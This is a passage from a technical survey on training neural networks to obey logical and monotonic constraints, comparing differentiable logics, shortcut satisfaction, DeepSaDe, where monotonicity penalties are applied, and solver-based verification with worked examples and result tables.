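If the symmetry rule is true, a network that labels a pair of sentences contradictory in only one order must be wrong in one of the two orders, so a violation proves an error even when the correct label is unknown. In the run described above, BERT broke the rule on 16.1% of caption pairs, so at least 8% of its predictions across all the pairs, counting both orders, were wrong. The penalties reduced that minimum to about 0.7%, but the true error rate could be far higher, because giving a pair the same wrong label in both orders doesn't break the rule.

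A model that never predicts contradiction obeys the symmetry rule perfectly, and such models exist. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on logic problems. Seven recognised no contradictions, and another five recognised fewer than 1% of them.

Training can also teach a model to satisfy a rule in this empty way. Yoon and colleagues compared their method with DPO, a standard way of training a model to prefer some answers to others. On the five datasets left out of training, the model changed its answer under negation 99% of the time with DPO and 85% with their method. But only 53% of the changed answers from DPO were of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks for a capital, compared with 98% from their method. Overall, the model changed its answer to another of the right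 kind about 83% of the time with their method and 52% with DPO.

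## Logical formulas as losses, and satisfaction that misses the point

Each penalty described so far fits one kind of rule. A *differentiable logic* turns any formula built from comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "implies" into a loss. One of the first designed for neural networks was DL2 (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019).

### From a formula to a number

DL2 translates the comparison t ≤ t′ into max(0, t − t′), so f(x) ≤ f(x′) becomes the pair penalty. "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses, which is zero only if both are zero. "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either is zero. DL2 has no operation for "not", so it moves each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, then reverses that comparison. It treats "if A then C" as "not A, or C". Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds, but this applies only to the inputs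 on which the program computes the loss.

Fuzzy logics give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 minus the truth value of the whole formula. In one version, product logic with the Reichenbach implication, "A and B" has the truth value ab, and "if A then C" has the truth value 1 − a + ac, where a, b and c are the truth values of A, B and C.

Suppose a network looks at a traffic sign and outputs the probabilities that it is red (a), that it is octagonal (b) and that it is a stop sign (c). The rule is "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". DL2 needs comparisons, so let a statement count as accepted at a probability of 0.5. The rule then reads "a < 0.5, or b < 0.5, or c ≥ 0.5". Leaving aside a constant that DL2 adds when a or b is exactly 0.5, the two losses are

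DL2: max(0, a − 0.5) × max(0, b − 0.5) × max(0, 0.5 − c)

product logic: ab(1 − c)

For a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, they give:

| | DL2 | Product logic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Slope in a (red) | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Slope in b (octagonal) | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Slope in c (stop sign) | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Loss if c rises to 0.6 | 0 | 0.288 |

Training moves each output against its slope, so both losses lower a and b and raise c. But the second loss is 21 times as large, so a penalty weight λ that suits one will not suit the other. DL2 stops changing the outputs once c reaches 0.5, while product logic continues until c is 1 or one of the conditions is 0. To compare such logics fairly, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) uses an algorithm that adjusts the weights of the task loss and the logic loss during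 training.

Some translations of formulas into losses can have zero gradient even when the formula is violated. In Łukasiewicz logic, "A and B" has the truth value max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the truth values of A and B. If both statements should be true but each has a value of 0.2, the result is 0, and it stays at 0 when either value changes slightly. DL2's loss for the same requirement is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and minimizing it raises both values.

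DL2 has a different weakness. It can give "A or B" a larger loss than A, even though "A or B" is true whenever A is. If A has a loss of 2 and B a loss of 3, for example, "A or B" has a loss of 6. Fuzzy logics can also give formulas the wrong truth value. "If P or P, then P" is always true, yet Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan calculate that its truth value, averaged over all values of P, is only 0.75 in product logic and 0.50 in Gödel logic, where "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger.

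### Searching near each training input

A rule often has to hold for every input in some region, but no program can add up a loss over infinitely many inputs. DL2 instead searches a small region around each training input for the point where the network breaks the rule most, then updates the network to reduce the loss there. The search, called projected gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that increases the violation and moves it back whenever it leaves the region. Minervini and Riedel's search for sentence pairs follows the same plan but edits words.

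The same search can test a finished network, in which case it is called an attack. An attack can find nothing even when violations exist. In 2025, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with the rule that the score for the correct digit must stay above a threshold when every pixel changes by up to 0.4. An attack found no violations on the networks trained with DL2 or fuzzy logic. The researchers then gave 500 images to Marabou, a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. For the DL2 network, Marabou proved the rule for all allowed changes to 73 images, found counterexamples for 283 and ran out of time on 144. For the fuzzy logic network, it proved the rule for only 27.

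Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. With DL2 and fuzzy logics, the loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so an attack that starts from an input that satisfies the rule has no gradient to follow towards a nearby violation. This makes the attack weak both as a test and as a source of training examples.

Their own logic, QLL, leaves out the cut-off at zero. The loss for t ≤ t′ is t − t′, which becomes more negative as the comparison holds by a wider margin. "And" is a smoothed maximum of the losses and "or" a smoothed minimum, so every part of a formula keeps some influence. Without a cut-off, the loss always favours a wider margin. They limit this effect by adjusting λ to keep the gradients of the rule loss and the task loss in proportion.

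They tested seven logics on three datasets. One rule, for pictures of clothes, requires a garment to score higher as its true class than as any kind of footwear, and a shoe to score higher as its true class than as any garment. Another requires the correct digit to keep the highest score when pixels change by up to 0.2. The third is for photographs of dice, where exactly one of each pair of opposite faces can be visible. The table gives shares of test images, averaged over five runs. Marabou timed out on the remaining images.

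| Rule | Trained with | Attack found a violation | Marabou found a violation | Marabou proved the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and shoes | No rule | 64.2% | 79.2% | 19.0% |
| | DL2 | 0.2% | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| | QLL | 1.0% | 0.8% | 87.2% |
| Digits | Gödel logic | 5.3% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| | DL2 | 29.6% | 63.2% | 10.4% |
| | QLL | 32.3% | 24.0% | 46.0% |
| Dice | No rule | 74.4% | 88.2% | 6.2% |
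| | DL2 | 10.0% | 90.3% | 3.2% |
| | QLL | 48.5% | 79.4% | 14.7% |

With Gödel logic, the attack found nearby violations for about one digit in twenty, while Marabou found them for almost every digit it checked. On the dice, DL2 seems to have made the network harder to attack without making it satisfy the rule more often. Marabou checked only a random subset of the test images, so its sample differed from the attack's, but sampling cannot explain gaps this large.

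QLL performed best on all three rules but lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Its results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the proved share on digits. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative and say they cannot adequately explain why QLL works better. They have no formula that turns a low rule loss into a guarantee, so a developer who wants one still has to run the solver.

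### Denying the condition

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so in the traffic sign example the network can satisfy the rule either by recognising stop signs or by no longer recognising that they are red. The slopes don't clearly favour either route. In product logic, the two slopes on the condition add up to 1.19, compared with 0.72 on the conclusion. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the term *shortcut satisfaction* for meeting a rule in an easy way that misses its point.

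Their clearest demonstration uses MNIST with all the labels for sixes removed. In place of those labels, they give the network the rule that an image is a 6 if the network reads it as a 9 when it is turned upside down. A network that learned this rule properly could recognise sixes without seeing a labelled one.

| Method | Accuracy | Rule satisfied on sixes | Condition denied | Image read as 6 |
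|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

DL2 raised the share of sixes that satisfy the rule from 27.4% to 91.3%, but the network still did not recognise a single six. It had learned to stop classifying upside-down sixes as nines. About a tenth of the test images are sixes, so 89% accuracy is close to the best possible for a network that never predicts "6". The network trained with the semantic loss, which Calanzone and colleagues also used to train LLaMA-2, satisfied the rule even more often but was less accurate than the network trained without any rule.

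A network can take this shortcut only if the condition depends on its own outputs. Here the condition is the network's prediction for the rotated image, which training can change. The transitivity rule for sentences is similar because it applies only when the network has predicted an entailment and a contradiction. If the condition depends only on the inputs, as in "if the applicant earns less than $5,000 and has no credit history, refuse the loan", training can change only whether the conclusion holds. The monotonic rule and DeepCTRL's threshold rule are also of this type, although a constant output can satisfy a monotonic rule.

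Some rules that look safe can be satisfied by unsafe behaviour. For example, "If an object is in front of the car, stop" has a condition about the world, but the car's input is an image, so a program has to recognise the object before it can apply the rule. If the network being trained does the recognising, it could satisfy the rule by failing to recognise the object.

### Learning which part of the rule to satisfy

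Li, Liu and colleagues replace DL2's product with a weighted average. For "not P, or Q", the loss is τ times the loss for "not P" plus (1 − τ) times the loss for Q, and training adjusts both τ and the network to minimize it. For "and", training adjusts the weights to maximize the average, so the most violated part counts most. Once the weights settle, the loss for "or" equals the smallest of its parts' losses and the loss for "and" equals the largest, so "A or B" no longer has a larger loss than A.

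Suppose "not P" has a loss of 0.4 and Q a loss of 0.9. In DL2's product, the slope for each part equals the other part's loss, so the slope is 0.9 for "not P" and 0.4 for Q. Training therefore pushes harder on "not P", which is already closer to true. With τ = 0.5, it pushes both equally at first.

They also drop the fixed λ and instead divide the squared rule loss by a variance that training updates to match the current size of the violations. As the violations shrink, the variance shrinks too, which gives the remaining violations more weight.

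With this method, the network classified 97.7% of the sixes correctly. On USPS, a different set of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 82.1% for a network trained with all the labels and 69.9% for DL2. But the shortcut remained for about half the sixes in MNIST, where the network still did not classify the rotated image as a 9. The paper's theorems cover the order of the losses and the convergence of the training procedure, but not whether τ will settle on the intended part of the rule, so the evidence that the method avoids shortcuts is experimental.

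Results on three other tasks also support the method. In the first, a network read handwritten sums, in which two operators such as + and × may not be adjacent. With 2% of the training data labelled and another 80% unlabelled, the share of examples that satisfied the rule rose from 64.0% to 82.4% and accuracy from 57.4% to 65.1%. DL2 improved accuracy to 62.9% but lowered satisfaction to 57.5%. In the second task, a network predicted shortest distances in a graph, where the distance from A to B must equal that from B to A and a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Satisfaction rose from 43.9% to 69.0% and the squared error fell from 8.90 to 7.09, while DL2 raised the error to 14.21. These distance rules have no condition that the network could make false, so avoiding that shortcut cannot explain the whole advantage. In the third task, image classification with 100 classes, the method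 also satisfied its rule more often than DL2 with each of three networks.

### DeepSaDe and counterexamples close to the data

A network can satisfy a rule in the intended way on every test input and still break it a short distance away. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) measured how often this happens with an *Adversity Index*, the share of data records that have a counterexample within a fixed distance. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1 and set the distance to 0.1, so all features could change at once, each by up to a tenth of its range. By the same measure, the average distance between two records in their datasets is between 0.75 and 0.97. They used Marabou to search for counterexamples and computed the index on training and test data together.

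They applied it to three tasks in which some of the data break the rule:

- predicting five kinds of spending for 41,417 households, where the total must not exceed the household's income and going out must not exceed 5% of it
- deciding on loans for 492 applicants, under the rule about low income and missing credit history
- sorting 793 songs into five genres, where a Beatles song must be rock or pop.

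For the households, they built two penalties like those in DL2, including max(0, predicted total − income). The other two tasks used the semantic loss and a fuzzy logic penalty. In each case they chose the smallest penalty weight that gave the fewest violations on validation data.

| Task | Method | Rule satisfied on test data | Records with a counterexample nearby | Prediction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
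| Households | Penalty | 93.5% | 97% | Squared error 30.5 | 4 minutes |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | Squared error 38.4 | 28 hours |
| Loans | Semantic loss | 100% | 0.2% | 80.2% correct | 45 seconds |
| | Fuzzy penalty | 100% | 0.2% | 80.0% correct | 45 seconds |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.0% correct | 7 minutes |
| Songs | Semantic loss | 99.97% | 42% | 82.5% correct | 2 minutes |
| | Fuzzy penalty | 99.97% | 29% | 76.5% correct | 3 minutes |
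| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.1% correct | 1.8 hours |

The household result makes sense because a network can obey the rule on a record and break it when the income changes slightly. Suppose the network predicts total spending of $48,000 for a household that earns $50,000. If the income in the record falls to $47,000, the network breaks the rule unless its prediction falls by at least $1,000. The penalty applied only to the training records, so nothing in training discouraged predictions that only just satisfied the rule. Fitting the labels also conflicted with the rule, because 35,317 of the 41,417 households (85%) actually broke one of the two limits.

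The radius may also allow larger changes than it seems to. If the highest income in the data were $1,000,000, a tenth of the range would be about $100,000, more than many households earn. Some of the counterexamples could then be households with almost no income and otherwise similar records. Similarly, if the song dataset numbers the artists, a change of 0.1 could turn another artist's song into a Beatles song. Such cases are real counterexamples to a rule about every possible input, but they are weaker evidence about the inputs the network is likely to receive.

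On the loan data, networks trained with either penalty satisfied the rule on every test record, but Marabou still found counterexamples for about one record per network (an index of 0.002 on 492 records). Most records could never have had a counterexample, because the rule applies only to applicants with no credit history, and a change of 0.1 can't turn an applicant with a credit history into one without.

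Unlike DL2, these experiments computed penalties only on the training records and did not search for violations nearby. The results therefore show what such penalties can miss, but not how much a search would have helped.

### What the guarantee costs

DeepSaDe trains most of the network in the ordinary way but uses a solver to set the last layer's weights. At each step, the program computes the ranges of the values entering the last layer when the inputs vary within their limits. It also copies the inputs used in the rule, such as income, directly to that layer. The solver then has to find weights that satisfy the rule for every combination of values in those ranges and fit as many of the labels as possible. To save time, the program first tries a few ordinary training steps and uses the solver only if all of them break the rule.

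Training the earlier layers changes the ranges and can undo the guarantee, so the program saves the best network from just before such an update. The constraint is hard only for inputs within the stated limits. Goyal and colleagues suggest setting these limits to the lowest and highest values in the training data, so the guarantee would not cover a household with a higher income than any in that data.

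DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the other methods. On the loan and song data, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. On the household data, DeepSaDe had the larger error, although Goyal and colleagues measured this only on records whose true spending obeyed the rules, about 15% of the total.

Two further tasks show that a hard constraint can lower or raise accuracy. In one, a network read four handwritten digits under the rule that the digits it reported must add up to more than 10. An ordinary network satisfied the rule in 88% of cases and got the whole answer right in 23.9%. DeepSaDe always satisfied the rule but got only 6.6% right, after 63 hours of training. In the other task, the network had to output a valid ranking of four kinds of sushi by a person's taste. The ordinary network almost never produced a valid ranking. The network trained with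 the semantic loss always did on the test data, but this took such a high penalty weight that it predicted the correct ranking for only 4.1% of people. DeepSaDe reached 11.1%. A hard constraint can therefore be more accurate than a penalty that needs a very large weight to enforce the rule.

### Faster guarantees for simpler rules

Later methods avoid the solver by restricting the kind of rule. Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation*, handle rules that confine the outputs to a bounded convex region, one without dents or holes. They fix a point inside the region, and the network predicts a direction from that point and a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the distance to the boundary. The result therefore always lies inside the region. For example, if the region is a circle of radius 10 around the origin, a prediction of "right, 0.5"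 means the point (5, 0).

They tested this on artificial data with 768 outputs and on hourly time series, where consecutive predictions must not differ too much. On the artificial data, test inputs covered a wider range than training inputs. An ordinary network stayed inside the region for 34.1% of the test inputs, one trained with multipliers for 91.2%, and the new method for all of them, with the lowest error. On the time series, the ordinary network obeyed the rule 89.4% of the time. Training with multipliers raised this to 98.0% but increased the relative error from 0.125 to 0.191, while the new method reached 100% with an error of 0.130.

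The usual alternative is to move each forbidden prediction to the nearest allowed point. This also guaranteed that predictions obeyed the rule and was slightly more accurate on the time series (0.124), but on the artificial data it took about 700 times as long per prediction.

As published, the method uses the same region for every input, so it could not express the household rule, in which the limit depends on each household's income. It also could not express most rules with "if" or "or", because the outputs they allow usually form a non-convex region, meaning one with dents or separate pieces. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues mention two other methods, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (2024) and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer (2025), that build non-convex constraints into a layer of the network.

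## Where the penalty is applied and where monotonicity holds

Guarantees by design restrict the network or the rule, so many developers keep the ordinary penalty and try to make it effective in more of the input space. For a monotonic rule, they must choose where to measure the network's slopes. Gupta and colleagues measure them at the training records, and Liu and colleagues at random points. *Monotonicity Regularization* (Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared these choices with a mixture of the two. The networks obeyed the rule mainly in the regions where training had applied the penalty. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues had presented the main results at a 2021 workshop, in *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*.

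### Training points, random points and mixtures

All three versions use the same formula:

penalty = average over the chosen points of Σ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The sum covers the monotonic features. The formula is Liu and colleagues' original, so the comparison tests Gupta and colleagues' choice of points rather than their exact method.

Training used mini-batches of 256 records and measured the slopes at one of these sets of points:

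- the 256 records themselves
- 1,024 random points, spread evenly over the box formed by the ranges of all the features
- 1,024 mixed points, each on the line between two points from a pool of the 256 records and 256 random points.

A mixed point is ta + (1 − t)b, where a and b are a pair of points and t is a random number between 0 and 1. About a quarter of the pairs contain two records, half contain a record and a random point, and a quarter contain two random points.

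### Violations on real records and at random points

The comparison used three datasets. COMPAS has 4,937 training records and 13 features, 4 of them monotonic. A set of Lending Club loans has 8,500 training records and 33 features, 11 of them monotonic. Blog Feedback has 47,287 training records and 280 features, 8 of them monotonic.

Monteiro and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of dataset and penalty, with a penalty weight λ of 10,000. From each training run, they kept the version that predicted the validation data best. They counted a point as a violation if the output had a negative slope, however slight, in at least one monotonic feature.

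| Dataset | Measure | No penalty | Penalty at random points | Penalty at training points | Penalty at mixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Violations, random points | 55.45% | 0.01% | 6.41% | 0.00% |
| | Violations, test records | 92.84% | 2.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Test accuracy | 68.5% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Loans | Violations, random points | 99.11% | 0.00% | 14.47% | 0.00% |
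| | Violations, test records | 100.00% | 6.94% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| | Test error (RMSE) | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Blogs | Violations, random points | 76.17% | 0.05% | 3.86% | 0.00% |
| | Violations, test records | 76.29% | 78.99% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| | Test error (RMSE) | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.143 |

The result is clearest on the blog data, where networks trained with the penalty at random points broke the rule at 0.05% of new random points but on 79% of real test records, about as often as networks trained without the penalty did on those records. On COMPAS and the loans, the same penalty removed most violations on real records, leaving rates of 2.16% and 6.94% respectively. These rates varied so much between runs that their 95% confidence intervals include zero.

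When the penalty was applied at the training records, the networks obeyed the rule on almost all test records but broke it at 4% to 14% of random points. Applying it at mixed points nearly eliminated violations on both the test records and the random points. The remaining 0.02% violation rate on the blog data is one or two of the 6,904 test records per network. Some of the improvement over training points may come from the number of points, since the mixed penalty used slopes at four times as many points in each step.

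Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the penalties did not significantly change predictive performance. The changes were small, but some exceeded the margins of error. On the loan data, all three penalties raised the error by 3% to 4%, and on the blog data the mixed penalty raised it by about 3%. On COMPAS, the mixed penalty changed accuracy by less than the margin of error.

### Why random points miss the data

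A random point has a 90% chance of falling in the central 90% of any one feature's range. With 100 features, the chance that it does so for all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so nearly every random point is close to the boundary of the box in at least one feature, and on average in ten. The same chance is 25% with the 13 features of COMPAS, 3% with the 33 features of the loan data, and less than one in a trillion with the 280 features of the blog data.

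Real records can lie on the boundary too. For example, many people have no prior convictions, the lowest possible value. Random points differ from real records mainly in how they combine values. Real features tend to depend on each other, but picking each value independently can produce a 19-year-old with 30 prior convictions. With hundreds of features, almost every random point contains many such combinations, so it is far from any real record.

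This explains how a network can obey the rule at random points and break it on real data, but not how often that happens. A network can generalise from the random points to the data, as it mostly did on COMPAS. The number of features is only part of the explanation. In an experiment with 500 artificial features, described below, the random penalty reduced violations on test records from 90% to 20%, but it had no such effect with the 280 features of the blog data.

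### How mixing reaches the space between

Monteiro and colleagues illustrate mixing with a ball of radius 1, whose centre stands for the data. In 100 dimensions, 99.997% of random points spread evenly through the ball are more than 0.9 from the centre. Moving each point a random fraction of the way to the centre spreads the distances almost evenly between 0 and 1, leaving only about 9% of the points beyond 0.9.

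In the actual method, lines from records to random points cross the space between the data and the edges of the box, and lines between pairs of records cross gaps within the data. Mixing therefore produces points at every distance from the data, but because the space has 280 dimensions, most locations are still far from any line used in training.

Monteiro and colleagues measured violations on records and at random points, the two kinds of points in the pool, but not at points between them. They also did not test a penalty that used both kinds of points without mixing them, which might have done equally well in the table. Their results therefore support using both kinds of points more strongly than they support mixing.

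### From zero penalty to a rule that holds

Liu and colleagues state that a network is monotonic if its penalty, averaged over the whole input region, is zero. The argument has four premises:

1. The penalty at a point is positive if any monotonic slope is negative there, and zero otherwise.
2. The average penalty over the sampling distribution is exactly zero.
3. Every small patch of the region has some chance of containing a sampled point.
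4. The network's output is continuous and made up of a finite number of smooth pieces, so a negative slope at one point means negative slopes throughout some small patch.

If a slope were negative anywhere in the region, it would be negative throughout a patch. Sampling would sometimes hit that patch, so the average penalty would be positive, contradicting the second premise. So no slope is negative, and the output cannot fall when a monotonic feature rises within the box.

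Continuity matters because a slope penalty can miss a sudden drop. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.30 up to a blood pressure of 140 and 0.20 above it. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the penalty is zero almost everywhere, yet the model breaks the rule. Decision trees can jump like this, but standard neural networks are continuous.

Points drawn uniformly at random satisfy the premise about coverage, because every patch of the box has some chance of containing one. The blog networks still broke the rule on 79% of real records, so their average penalty must have been slightly above zero. Suppose the data fill one trillionth of the box and the slope is −1 throughout that region. These violations add only 10⁻¹² to the average penalty, or 10⁻⁸ to the total loss after multiplication by λ = 10,000. With 1,024 random points per training step, a point would land in that region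 about once in a billion steps.

Training estimates the true average from a finite number of points. Liu and colleagues argue that drawing new points at every step covers the input region well over thousands of steps. But dividing each of the 13 COMPAS features into ten intervals gives 10¹³ cells, and 1,024 points per step over 10,000 steps can visit at most about one cell in a million. A network whose slopes change slowly may not need a point in every cell, but the penalty does not guarantee that they change slowly. Each point also tests the network only at that step, and later steps can introduce new violations. Liu and colleagues also check the network with a solver, increasing λ until the solver certifies it.

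Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this limit for networks trained to satisfy a physical equation through a penalty at a finite set of points. For any other point inside the region, they construct a smooth bump that changes the output there by any chosen amount. The bump and all its derivatives used in the loss are zero at the sampled points, so the loss does not change. The same construction works for a slope penalty, because a tall enough bump forces the output to fall somewhere. Anwer and colleagues point out that a particular network may be unable to represent the bump. The proof therefore shows that a zero penalty on a finite sample does not imply the rule, but not that a given network breaks it. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports a case in which the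 penalty vanished on a fixed grid while violations remained between the grid points.

Even a true average penalty of zero doesn't show that the rule holds outside the sampled region. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained a network to predict a vibration that dies away, with a penalty on the equation of motion at 30 times between 0 and 1. The network reproduced the vibration over that interval, but beyond it the predictions drifted and the oscillation disappeared. The boundary of the sampled region often depends on the training data. For a related condition in game theory, *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) suggests drawing penalty points from the smallest box that contains the training samples. If a developer did the same with patient records whose highest blood pressure was 190, the penalty would never apply to a patient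 at 200.

### When the inputs shift

Monteiro and colleagues tested shifted inputs on artificial data with 100 to 500 features. For 100 features, they generated 30 random numbers per record and made each feature a weighted sum of them, so the records occupied only a small part of the feature space. For the shifted test set, they replaced each weight with 80% of a new random value plus 20% of the old weight. Without a penalty, the error was 12 to 15 times as high on the shifted data as on unshifted data. The table gives the share of shifted test records on which the networks broke the rule.

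| Features (monotonic) | No penalty | Penalty at random points | Penalty at training points | Penalty at mixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20) | 99.99% | 3.49% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| 200 (40) | 94.96% | 4.62% | 0.58% | 0.44% |
| 400 (80) | 96.56% | 11.36% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 500 (100) | 90.01% | 19.90% | 5.57% | 0.42% |

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the shift significantly affects the training-point penalty when there are many features. This rests on one result, 5.57% violations with 500 features, since up to 400 features that penalty did about as well as the mixed one. They don't report violations on unshifted test records, so it is unclear how much of the 5.57% the shift caused. Although the shift affected accuracy, it may have been a mild test of monotonicity, because all the weights were positive before and after it, so the features tended to rise and fall together in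 both sets.

Recent tests of penalised networks on shifted inputs are rare, and the best example gives mixed results. Peng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *R&F-Inventory*, predict how many times an advertising campaign can show its advert and how many people it can reach. Neither number should fall when the campaign runs longer or the advertiser offers a higher price. They held out the campaigns that combined high prices with long schedules and trained on the rest.

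On the held-out campaigns, a model with Sill and Abu-Mostafa's hints broke the rule for 31% of comparable pairs when predicting how many times the advert would appear, and for 11% when predicting how many people it would reach. An unconstrained model made of decision trees broke it for 61% and 56%. A model trained with Gupta and colleagues' penalty never broke it in either prediction, although the penalty had been applied only to less ambitious campaigns. This model also had the lowest average error for the number of appearances. A penalty can therefore make a model obey a rule on inputs beyond the training data, at least when the rule covers only two features. Peng and colleagues do not report violation rates on campaigns like those in training, so the hint model may have broken the rule just as often there.

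### What a satisfaction rate leaves out

The blog networks trained with the random-point penalty had a satisfaction rate of 99.95% on random test points and 21% on real ones, so the rate means little without a description of the test points.

The results also depend on the kind of test. Monteiro and colleagues measured the slope at each record, which shows the effect of a very small change in a feature. Gupta and colleagues moved one feature across its whole range in the training data while holding the others fixed, and counted a record as a success only if the output never moved in the wrong direction. Their network passed for 98.5% of records in a dataset on airline extras, such as paid seat choice, but for only 85.6% in a census dataset, where predicted income should rise with education. They suggest that some of the failures reflect real patterns, because education and income had a correlation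 of only 0.33. But the correlation could also be that low if more education never lowered anyone's expected income but many other things affected it.

In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) compared several tests on the same networks. The networks take 24 successive values, such as the share of a credit limit a customer has used, and output a risk score that should never fall when any value rises. Tan trained two types of network with a pair penalty (λ = 1) on artificial data in which risk depended on the highest value.

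| Test pairs | Violations without penalty | Violations with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random increases | 9.5% to 13.7% | 6.3% to 6.7% |
| Increases found by a search | 31.3% to 40.7% | 25.2% to 30.7% |
| One value increased at a time | 36.7% to 39.3% | 34.3% to 36.0% |

The penalty seems to have removed a third to a half of the violations on random increases, but it made little difference when only one value rose. Tan notes that a larger λ would reduce violations but lower accuracy somewhat. Tan also tested networks on shifted inputs, but not the ones trained with a penalty.

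The most relevant test points for a bank or hospital are the records it receives. Measuring the network's slopes on these records requires no labels, so the institution can repeat the test every month and notice if the inputs have moved to a region where the network breaks the rule. It can also vary each important feature across a realistic range, as Gupta and colleagues did, to find violations that the slope at the record would miss.

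## Checking monotonicity exactly with solvers

Tests on records or random points can miss the places where a network breaks a rule. A solver can check every input in a region, because it either finds values that satisfy a list of conditions or proves that none exist. In 2020, two research groups built solver-based methods for monotonic networks. One method looks for the worst violation at each record and corrects the network's predictions. The other raises the penalty weight λ until the solver proves that the network is monotonic.

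### Writing a network as switches

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, y). The sum is linear, so a solver can use it directly. The maximum becomes two conditional statements, one for when the neuron is on (if y > 0, then z = y) and one for when it is off (if y ≤ 0, then z = 0). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and computers can quickly decide whether a list of linear conditions has a solution. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible on/off settings, which is too many to check one by one when n is large.

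Some solvers, called SMT solvers, work with the conditional statements themselves. Others solve mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For these, let s be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values that y can take in the region. Four inequalities then describe the neuron:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u × s,  z ≤ y − l × (1 − s)

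If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = y. If s = 0, the first and third force z = 0.

To look for a counterexample to a monotonic rule, a program gives the solver two copies of the network, one with input x and one with input x′. It adds the conditions that x′ is higher than x in one feature and equal to it in all others, and that f(x′) < f(x). Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the network obeys the rule for that feature throughout the region.

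A program can also check the slopes instead of pairs. Take a network with one input between −1 and 3 and two neurons:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Its slope depends only on the switches:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Slope | Inputs with this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | −1 to 0 |
| on | off | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| on | on | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| off | on | −1 | none |

The only setting with a negative slope would need an x that is both at most 0 and at least 1. No such x exists, so the network is monotonic. If the second neuron's weight were −3 instead of −1, the slope between 1 and 3 would be 2 − 3 = −1. The solver could then return the pair 1 and 3, for which the output falls from 2 to 0.

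### The worst violation at each record

Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues presented a system called COMET in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). COMET starts from one record at a time and searches the whole allowed range of the monotonic feature. Suppose a network predicts these risks for one patient at five blood pressures:

| Pressure | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
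|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If the patient's actual pressure is 130, COMET finds two counterexamples. Among lower pressures, the worst violation is at 120, where the predicted risk is 0.30. Among higher pressures, it is at 140, where the predicted risk is 0.25. A penalty that compares 130 only with 131 would not directly measure either violation.

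Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET on four datasets:

- Auto MPG, where a car's fuel economy should fall as its weight, engine displacement and horsepower rise
- Boston Housing, where prices should rise with the number of rooms and fall with the crime rate
- Heart Disease, where risk should rise with blood pressure and cholesterol
- Adult, where predicted income should rise with capital gains and weekly working hours.

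They first trained ordinary networks and chose the best settings for each dataset. They then counted the records for which the solver could find a counterexample. Their preprint gives results for each combination of features. The table shows averages over three random data splits. Its last column is calculated from the preprint's counts of test counterexamples before and after the training described below.

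| Data | Features searched | Test records with a counterexample | Reduction after COMET's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | Weight | 6.4% | 60% |
| | Displacement | 53.0% | 72% |
| | All three | 54.7% | 62% |
| Boston Housing | Rooms | 7.9% | 21% |
| | Crime rate | 16.5% | 58% |
| Heart Disease | Blood pressure | 74.9% | 86% |
| | Cholesterol | 88.0% | 80% |
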